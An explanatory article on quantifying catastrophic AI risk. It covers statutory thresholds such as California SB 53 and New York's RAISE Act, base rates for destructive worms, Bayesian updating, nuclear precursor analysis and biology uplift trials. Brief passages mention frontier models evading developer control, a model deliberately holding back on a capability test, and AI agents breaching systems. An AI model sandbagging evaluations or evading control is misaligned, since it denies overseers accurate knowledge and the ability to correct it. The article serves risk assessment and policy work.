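# Estimating and reporting catastrophic AI risk in cyber, biology, autonomous systems and infrastructure

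## What is being estimated, and for whom

Assessing catastrophic AI risk means estimating how likely an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to contribute to a very large harm, and how large that harm would be. Such harms include an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, a cyberattack that shuts down critical infrastructure, and an AI system that its operators can no longer correct or switch off. The work concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which few companies build. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the European Union's code of practice for such models, includes a statement from the code's drafters that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the strictest duties.

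Estimators have many small events to learn from in cyber but hardly any in biology. In October 2026 the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* reported that AI agents from four large developers had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia during the year. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed for the article, said that biological and chemical terrorism had so far produced no major incident of this kind.

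Specialists do not agree on method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field that lacks a stable scientific consensus and whose emerging practices often conflict with established risk management. Two people who refer to "the risk" from a model may well mean different quantities, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Risk, baseline and uplift

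The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 that a risk has three parts: a scenario (what can happen), the likelihood of that scenario, and its consequences. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry this definition over to AI. They note that ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards, also combines the probability of harm with its severity. Written out, a risk is a list of triplets:

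R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Each s is a harmful scenario, p is the probability that it happens within a stated period, and x is its severity, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit.

Multiplying each p by its x and adding up the results gives the expected harm. This single number is convenient, but it doesn't show how likely or severe each scenario is. A 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 0.01% chance of 100,000 deaths both come to ten expected deaths, although only the larger event would overwhelm any hospital system. The list of triplets is therefore worth keeping even when someone also reports the expected harm.

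*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) splits the likelihood further, into how often someone sets off a harmful chain of events and the probability that the chain runs to its end. It then multiplies both by the resulting harm. The goal is a checkable claim, such as a stated percentage chance that annual cyber damage exceeds a stated sum. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome. But if the prediction is a tenfold rise and the yearly figures do not change, the model's builders know that something in it was wrong and can look for the error.

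Touzet and colleagues treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk and its capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate. To turn a score into a probability of harm, someone also has to specify who would misuse the capability, against which target and by what route.

Baseline risk is the risk without the AI capability in question, and uplift is what the capability adds. The baseline is above zero because people could start epidemics and break into computers long before chatbots existed. "Uplift" can mean an increase in what a person is able to do or an increase in the resulting risk. Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates the second from the first. It estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise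 a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti equates this increase of 0.85 percentage points in annual probability with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.0085), a figure that no test of laboratory skill could provide.

Righetti's result is also a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some other stated thing is true. The notation is P(E | C), the probability of event E given condition C. A conditional forecast carries no claim about whether C will come true. The overall probability of E mixes both cases:

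P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed biosecurity specialists on the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. A single forecaster who gave both numbers could think the condition at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%, though medians across a group need not obey this formula exactly. So the survey's "baseline" is the risk in the world the experts expected, including any AI they expected in it. Murray and colleagues use "baseline" for attackers with little or no AI. Subtracting one kind of baseline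 where the other belongs gives the wrong uplift.

Each of these numbers reflects both randomness and ignorance. Randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in outcomes that would remain even if we understood the process perfectly. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is a lack of knowledge about the process. A gambler who knows that a die is fair faces only randomness. If he suspects that it is loaded but doesn't know how, he also faces ignorance, which he can reduce by watching more throws.

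Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to ignorance. The history is short, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it part by part. A single percentage doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. For example, one evaluator may be sure that the annual probability of some event is 1%, while another is 91% confident that it is 0.1% but gives a 9% chance that it is 10%. Both will report about 1%, though the second has far more to gain from another month of testing.

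### Who makes the estimates, and what for

Developers have the models first, and California law now requires the large ones to assess them. Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces as enacted, places its fullest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. They must also publish a summary of their assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

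New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes nearly the same duties. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), directs the summaries to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

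Companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. They report the results to the Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market, and release it only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code doesn't specify the form of the estimate, so a developer may submit a probability distribution or a one-word rating such as "moderate".

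Other bodies check the developers' work or produce their own numbers. According to Casper, government institutes in the United States and Britain concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risk, as the companies do. The Code also requires signatories to bring in evaluators who are independent of the developer in finance, operations and management. Signatories can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. Forecasting groups such as the Forecasting Research Institute put questions to specialists and to superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of highly accurate forecasts. Researchers at SaferAI, where Murray and most of Touzet's co-authors work, build risk models whose estimates are meant to inform decisions on whether to deploy and to be compared with limits that regulators might set.

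These users need different numbers. A company about to release a model wants to know how much risk the model would add with its safeguards on. A health ministry deciding how much vaccine to stockpile wants to know the total risk of an epidemic from every cause. A release can add very little to a total that is already high, so a reader who confuses the two figures will be too relaxed or too alarmed.

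### Two errors and Cromwell's rule

Estimators can wrongly take an absence of events, or a failed test, to mean that the probability is zero. They can also make the opposite mistake of treating "we cannot rule it out" as if it meant "it will happen".

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about a forecasting contest, illustrates how little the absence of a catastrophe can prove. Superforecasters in the contest put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and domain experts put it at 3%. If humanity survives to 2100, a reader who began by trusting the two groups equally would favour the superforecasters by only about 51 to 49, because they gave that outcome 99.6% and the experts gave it 97%. The absence of an event is stronger evidence when the event would otherwise be frequent. Murray and colleagues take the lack of biological attacks in recent years as an upper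 bound on that risk, but such a bound is compatible with a small risk as well as with none.

The opposite error often comes from leaving out the dates. Almost any steady risk approaches certainty over a long enough period. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − 0.997ⁿ, which passes one half only after about 230 years. Casper may well be right in telling the Gazette that "Something's eventually going to happen," but the statement gives no date. Casper also spoke of "credible risks" within months or a year or two, which means that the event could happen soon, a weaker claim than a forecast that it will.

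Bayes' formula shows what a failed test should do to an estimate. Let H be the hypothesis that a model can carry out some dangerous task, and let E be the evidence that it failed a test of that task. Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability before the test, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability after it. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that a model has the ability being tested. A model without the ability always fails, while a model with it fails one time in five, perhaps because the testers gave it poor tools or because it held back. If the model fails, the posterior is (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7), or about 8%. The failure reduces the probability by nearly three quarters, but would reduce it to zero only if a model with the ability never failed the test.

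If the prior is exactly 0, the top of the fraction is 0, and so is the posterior. If the prior is exactly 1, the terms with "not H" vanish, which leaves a number divided by itself, so the posterior is 1. In both cases, no evidence can change the person's mind. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice never to assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone does not settle. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 implored the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

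Unlike a prior of zero, a small prior can rise substantially with evidence. If the prior is 0.1%, evidence that is 100 times likelier if H is true than if H is false raises the probability to about 9%, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 91%. But the rule excludes only probabilities of 0 and 1, so it doesn't support any particular small number. A prior of one in a billion satisfies the rule and is almost as hard to shift as zero.

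### Writing the question

A probability estimate needs a question that specifies an event, a threshold of harm, a time window, a causal test for how the AI must be involved, and a comparison case. Published definitions vary widely on most of these, and scholars offer no standard definition. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, finds no single crisp definition of a "global catastrophic risk".

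The table compares the two American statutes and the European code with three surveys. One is the epidemic survey. Another, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, polled national security practitioners in 2026. The third, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers a recurring poll called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

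| Text or survey | Threshold of harm | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (AGORA) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | A frontier model "materially contributes" by giving expert-level help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control |
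| New York RAISE Act, 2026 text (New York State Senate) | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU Code of Practice (Future of Life Institute) | No figure; a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | Risk specific to the most advanced capabilities; four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation |
| Epidemic survey (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | None in the main question; AI abilities enter as conditions |
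| National security survey (Institute for Security and Technology) | At least 10 million deaths, by 2050 | AI causes the catastrophe |
| LEAP, ninth wave (Forecasting Research Institute) | Deaths of more than 10% of the world's population | Two versions: from any source, and directly caused by AI |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times California's figure. Percentages from different rows are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

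Legislators chose the legal thresholds and have changed them. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York also started at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and lowered the threshold to California's number in the final text. Casper and co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center adopted the new threshold to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident.

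The exact wording of a threshold also affects which events count. California's statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so a chemical release that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would qualify, although Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison shortens the test to "50+ deaths". The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion but might never meet it.

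Both states' definitions refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" without giving a time window. That suits a legal duty, but a forecaster needs to know what period an estimate should cover. An estimate should also state when it was made. The national security survey ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili warned that it closed just before an autonomous AI agent broke into another company's infrastructure.

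The causal test is the hardest part of the definition to write. An event is AI-assisted if people used AI at any point, and AI-caused if it would not have happened without the AI. SB 53 uses the phrase "materially contribute" without defining it. It also counts expert-level assistance to a human for weapons, but for cyberattacks it requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. A criminal gang that closely supervised an AI tool while it crippled a hospital network would therefore seem to fall outside the cyberattack clause. The EU's definition of cyber offence would cover the gang, since it includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low cyber risk under SB 53 and a high one under the EU definition.

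Counting AI-assisted events also becomes less informative once most attackers use AI for routine work, because nearly every attack will then be AI-assisted, including those that would have succeeded anyway. Identifying the attacks that succeeded because of AI requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. SB 53 contains a rudimentary version of this comparison. It excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models). A developer therefore cannot discount a danger because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, and a company that measures its new model only against models already on sale is not making the comparison in the statute.

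### From a vague question to an answerable one

"Could AI cause a cyber catastrophe?" has the answer yes, and would still have that answer if the chance were one in a million. A version that forecasters can work with needs three linked parts:

(A) What is the probability that at least one cyberattack in 2027 causes, within six months of its start, more than $1 billion in direct losses worldwide or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries? (B) What is the probability of at least one such attack in which an AI model carried out or supplied a step without which the attack would have failed? (C) What would the answer to A be if neither attackers nor defenders had any AI model released after 2022?

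Part A defines the event, the threshold and the time window. Part B adds the causal test, so its answer can never exceed the answer to A. LEAP pairs its questions in the same way, with one about catastrophe from any source and one about catastrophe that AI directly causes. Part C is the comparison case, and the uplift in risk is A minus C, which need not equal B. Suppose a forecaster answers 6%, 4% and 5%. AI would be essential to two-thirds of the catastrophe risk but would raise the total by only one percentage point, because without AI some attackers would have found another way in and defenders would have lost their AI tools too. To isolate misuse, a forecaster could leave the defenders' tools in place in C, which would probably lower C and increase the uplift.

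The wording still involves choices that someone has to defend. For example, "direct losses" leaves out customers' lost business, which may be most of the total loss after a long outage. Part A can be resolved from public records of losses and casualties. A named panel would have to rule on part B, since investigators may never learn which tools the attackers used. Part C can never be resolved, because nobody will observe a 2027 without those models, so any figure for uplift rests partly on a judgement about what attackers and defenders would otherwise have done.

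## Starting from the record when events are few or absent

Part A of that question, about any very large cyberattack, at least has a historical record. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for what has changed. For a catastrophe, there may be only one or two similar past events, or none.

### Two worms in sixteen years

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research centre GovAI, study worms that also encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. They count two since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage, both in 2017: WannaCry, apparently a North Korean attempt to raise money, and NotPetya, whose makers aimed it at Ukraine. Assuming a constant rate from 2009 to 2025, they put the chance of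 such an attack at about 13% a year. That is two events divided by 16 years. (Counting both the first and the last year gives 17 years and 12%.)

Two events leave the true rate very uncertain. In the simplest model, events arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per year, and the number k that occur in n years follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

An exact 95% interval contains every value of λ for which the observed count would not be too surprising. Its lower end is the rate at which two or more events would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would. For two events in 16 years, the interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.45 events a year, a 30-fold range from one worm every 66 years to one every two years or so.

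Even this interval is too narrow, because the two worms were not independent. Both relied on exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) developed by the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits in April 2017, and both attacks followed within three months. If we count leaks instead of worms, the record contains one event, and the interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.35 leaks a year. We also can't infer much from one leak about how many worms the next would produce.

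The damage figures are based on even less evidence. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, which together average roughly $0.7 billion a year. Without NotPetya, the average would be about $60 million a year.

### Choosing the reference class

The reference class is the set of past events that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. Halstead and Righetti also use the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of major attacks, which allows several other counts. Each period in the table runs from the end of its first year to the end of its last.

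| Reference class | Events | Years | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major worms of all kinds, 1998–2023 | 17 | 25 | 0.68 |
| Major data-damaging worms, 1998–2023 | 4 | 25 | 0.16 |
| Data-damaging worms costing over $1 billion, 2009–2025 | 2 | 16 | 0.13 |
| Exploit leaks that led to such worms, 2009–2025 | 1 | 16 | 0.06 |
| Data-damaging worms costing over $1 billion, 2017–2025, after NotPetya | 0 | 8 | 0 |

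A broad class has more events, but they resemble the target less. The class that matters most for AI risk, billion-dollar worms that attackers could not have built without AI, contained no events by the end of 2025. Forecasters can guard against picking a class for its convenient rate by choosing one before they calculate any rates and by reporting results for two or three plausible alternatives. The spread between those results reflects uncertainty about which class to use, which the Poisson interval does not include.

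It is also unclear which events belong in a class. Johansmeyer's dataset includes a worm only if some public source claims it cost more than $800 million. Halstead and Righetti distrust many of these claims, such as $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, because the sources give no method. They still accept the dataset as weak evidence of a trend, since they see no reason why the exaggeration would have changed over time.

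That trend is a steep decline. Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared before 2005, when lower-skilled hackers could still write them. ILOVEYOU, which corrupted documents on some 50 million systems in 2000, took about two person-weeks to write. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya needed at least a person-year of state-level skill. In between, Microsoft introduced spam filters and regular security updates. After it changed the default update setting in Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. The data-damaging worms in the second and third rows therefore came from different kinds of attacker facing different defences, even though their rates are close (0.16 and 0.13).

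AI could make such attacks easier again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, previewed in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. Attackers had no comparable tool during the years on which the 13% figure is based. Defenders can use such models too, and Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to rise mainly in the first weeks or months after a release, before users have installed the new patches. They consider the longer-term effect ambiguous.

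A forecaster can crudely allow for a changing world by giving old years less weight. If each year counts for half, two events in 16 years become one event in eight years. The rate is still 0.125 a year, but the interval widens to between 0.003 and 0.70. This adjustment accounts for doubt about the record but does not show whether the risk has gone up or down. To estimate that, the forecaster needs a risk model with an estimate of how AI changes each step of an attack.

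### When nothing has happened

The last row of the table has no events in eight years. Dividing zero by eight gives a rate of zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule. But a clean record still sets an upper limit on the risk.

Let p be the probability of an event in any one year, and assume that p stays constant and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

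(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Fifty years without an event give an upper bound of about 6% a year (5.8% without the approximation).

If the true risk were above the 95% upper bound, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The bound is not a best estimate of the risk. The probability that the risk lies below it depends on a prior, so it is not necessarily 95%. The bound also falls slowly as the clean record grows. Murray and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Supporting that limit from a clean record alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one plane.

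A single estimate from zero events requires a prior. Laplace's rule of succession initially treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s events in n years, the average of the updated distribution is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/(n + 2) if nothing has happened. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. With this prior, the updated average is (s + ½)/(n + 1).

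| Years without an event | 95% upper bound (exact) | Laplace estimate | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Both priors are meant to be neutral, but Laplace's annual estimate is about twice the Jeffreys estimate. After 50 years without an event, Laplace's prior implies about a 50% chance of at least one in the next 50, and the Jeffreys prior about 29%. Both formulas use only the count, so Laplace's gives the same 1.9% annual chance to every event that has not happened in 50 years, however far-fetched. Someone who applied it to 100 different unprecedented catastrophes would expect about two of them every year. These formulas are a useful starting point when a forecaster knows almost nothing else, which is rare.

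The two medians from the epidemic survey, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, show how little a quiet half-century can settle. Suppose that 50 years pass without an event:

- If the annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of this is 0.997⁵⁰, or about 86%.
- If the annual risk is 1.5%, it is 0.985⁵⁰, or about 47%.

The record favours the lower figure by less than two to one. Someone who began with even odds would end at about 65 to 35, and it would take nearly 250 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1. The 1.5% forecast was also conditional, so quiet years before AI met the condition are almost no evidence about it.

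### Estimating large events from small ones

A record with few large events may still contain thousands of smaller ones. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used such a record to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 had been. Their database listed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They set the threshold at 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York, and removed that attack from the data. The deadliest remaining attack, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, had killed about 500 people, so they had to extrapolate to a death toll more than five times as large as any in the remaining data.

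They modelled only the tail of the distribution, which in their main analysis meant attacks that killed at least ten people. Their leading candidate was a power law, in which the probability of x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). They estimated α at about 2.4, so attacks of at least a given size become about 2.6 times rarer each time that size doubles. On this curve, a single deadly attack has about a 2.7 in 100,000 chance of killing 2,749 people or more. Across 13,274 attacks, the expected number of such events is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%.

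To measure how far the answer depended on chance features of the data, Clauset and Woodard used a method called the bootstrap. They drew attacks at random from the real list, allowing repeats, until they had a new list of the same length. They then refitted the curve, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the results ran from about 20% to 40%. They also tried other curves:

| Model of the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
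|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, tail starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, start of tail estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |

Clauset and Woodard could not determine from statistical tests which kind of curve was right, so they reported a range of 11–35% and concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier. Another reasonable choice, modelling each type of weapon separately, raised their estimate to 56%.

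Their forecasts for 2012–2021 depended even more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve. The chance of another attack of that size was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with about 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. Such swings were realistic, since the yearly count had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, but the share of attacks that killed at least ten people had stayed around 8%.

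The method treats attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption and how the method models extreme events. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also objected to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard agree that the assumption cannot be strictly true, but argue that the data support it at a global scale over decades. They add that the record already reflects past efforts to prevent attacks, so the forecast assumes similar efforts in future.

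Cyber risk is the natural place to try this approach because it has so many small events. The approach would work only if the same process produces small and large losses, which is doubtful for worms because, unlike ordinary break-ins, they spread by themselves. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size, so biology offers little data to fit. If AI gave small groups access to much deadlier weapons, it would also change the shape of the curve, and earlier data could not show by how much.

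### Learning from near misses

Near misses are another source of evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied them systematically since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event or equipment fault that could have been part of a sequence of events that damaged a reactor's core.

NRC analysts work from the reports that nuclear plants must file when something goes wrong. They discard most of the reports, then enter each remaining event into a computer model of the plant. If a pump failed, for example, they mark it as failed in the model and calculate the probability that enough other safeguards would also have failed for the core to be damaged. If equipment was faulty but not needed at the time, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.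 NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally sets the threshold for a precursor at one in a million, and for a "significant" precursor at one in a thousand.

The highest value on the list of significant precursors is 0.4, for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. An engineer started it while using a candle to check for air leaks. An instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 has the second-highest value, 0.3. The most recent precursor on the list, at Davis-Besse in 2002, has a value of 0.006.

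In its simplest form, the method turns precursors into an accident rate by adding up their conditional probabilities, q, and dividing by the years of operation, T:

rate ≈ (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ) / T

Suppose a fleet runs for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident but has one precursor with a 0.4 probability of leading to an accident and ten with a probability of 0.01 each. These probabilities add up to 0.5, so the estimated rate is 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005 accidents per reactor-year. From the absence of accidents alone, we could conclude by the rule of three only that the rate was probably below 0.003.

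*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the programme's first results. Analysts found 169 precursors among about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and estimated a rate of 0.0023 severe core-damage accidents per reactor-year, which would mean about one every four years for a fleet of 100 reactors. The rate for 1980–1981 was 0.00016, or about one every 60 years for the same fleet. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra protection and weaker links between failures. The analysts used the same selection criteria for both periods, but later changed their criteria and models so often that Sattison advises against reading an overall trend from the programme's reports.

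A few near misses can dominate the total risk, just as NotPetya dominates the damage from worms. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors for 2015–2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the combined risk. A count of incidents would not show this. The count may also rise only because people have become better at noticing or reporting problems.

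The nuclear programme depends on conditions that AI risk assessment mostly lacks. Plants are legally required to report, and resident inspectors can easily detect when they fail to. Sattison also stresses the need for mature risk models and consistent selection criteria. An evaluator cannot assign a conditional probability to a near miss without a model of what else would have had to go wrong, and this also applies to the AI incidents of 2026.

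The 2017 worms show why it is hard to decide how much weight to give a near miss. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch", which halted the attack after seven hours. NotPetya nearly wiped all of the shipping company Maersk's data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of either worm could have done around $100 billion of damage. If an analyst thinks there was a 20% chance that WannaCry would have had no kill switch and done that much damage, it counts as 0.2 of a $100 billion event in 16 years, or about 1.3% a year. At 5% the figure would be 0.3% a year, and at 50%, 3%. Nuclear analysts can calculate the corresponding probability from a model of the plant, but for WannaCry an analyst has to judge how easily the code could have been written differently.

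## Reading test results: what a capability evaluation shows about risk

Almost no large biological attacks are on record, so most of the evidence about a new model's biological risk comes from tests. A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do, or what people can do with its help. Evaluators also look at how people have misused earlier models. The table orders these kinds of evidence from the easiest to collect to the closest to real harm.

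| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Whether the model answers hard questions correctly | Whether a user would know what to ask and could act on the answer |
| Agent task | Whether the model completes a long piece of computer work | All physical work |
| Expert red-teaming | How much dangerous help specialists can get from the model | How a novice would fare |
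| Controlled uplift trial | How much better people do with the model than without it | Motive, secrecy, buying materials, and later models |
| Observed misuse | What real users have attempted | Attempts that nobody noticed, and whether any would have worked |

None of this evidence shows how many people want to start an epidemic or how many would die in one.

### Questions and computer tasks

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct with four statements and about a 1 in 1,000 chance with ten.

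*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues, scored only 22%. In 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Models therefore had practical knowledge that few people have, but it was unclear whether a novice could use it.

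Zhang and colleagues tested this on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered questions from the VCT and other tests, sometimes with the internet alone and sometimes with several leading models as well. They scored 5% on the VCT without AI and 28% with it, above the experts' score. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks. On one coding task, the average score was 17% without AI and 78% with it.

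Across all eight benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

AI did not improve novices' scores on one benchmark, a long virology design task. They scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had little to add because they had given everyone the key published paper, so participants had to interpret it but didn't have to find it.

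### A trial in a real laboratory

The same month, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest randomised trial to that date of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

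Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 people to use only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance.

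The five tasks used harmless materials but drew on skills that someone would need to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and production of a harmless virus. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three.

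| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

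The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no difference. Every interval in the table includes 1. For pipetting and the last three tasks, the percentages are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

There were still signs that AI helped. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

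Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, which gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 86% probability that the true ratio was above 1. This estimate uses far more data than a comparison based on the nine people who completed the core tasks, but the analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one of the same precision.

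### What the null result excludes

The main comparison gave a P value of 0.76. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. This is not the probability that AI is useless. The interval is more informative because it shows which effects would fit the result.

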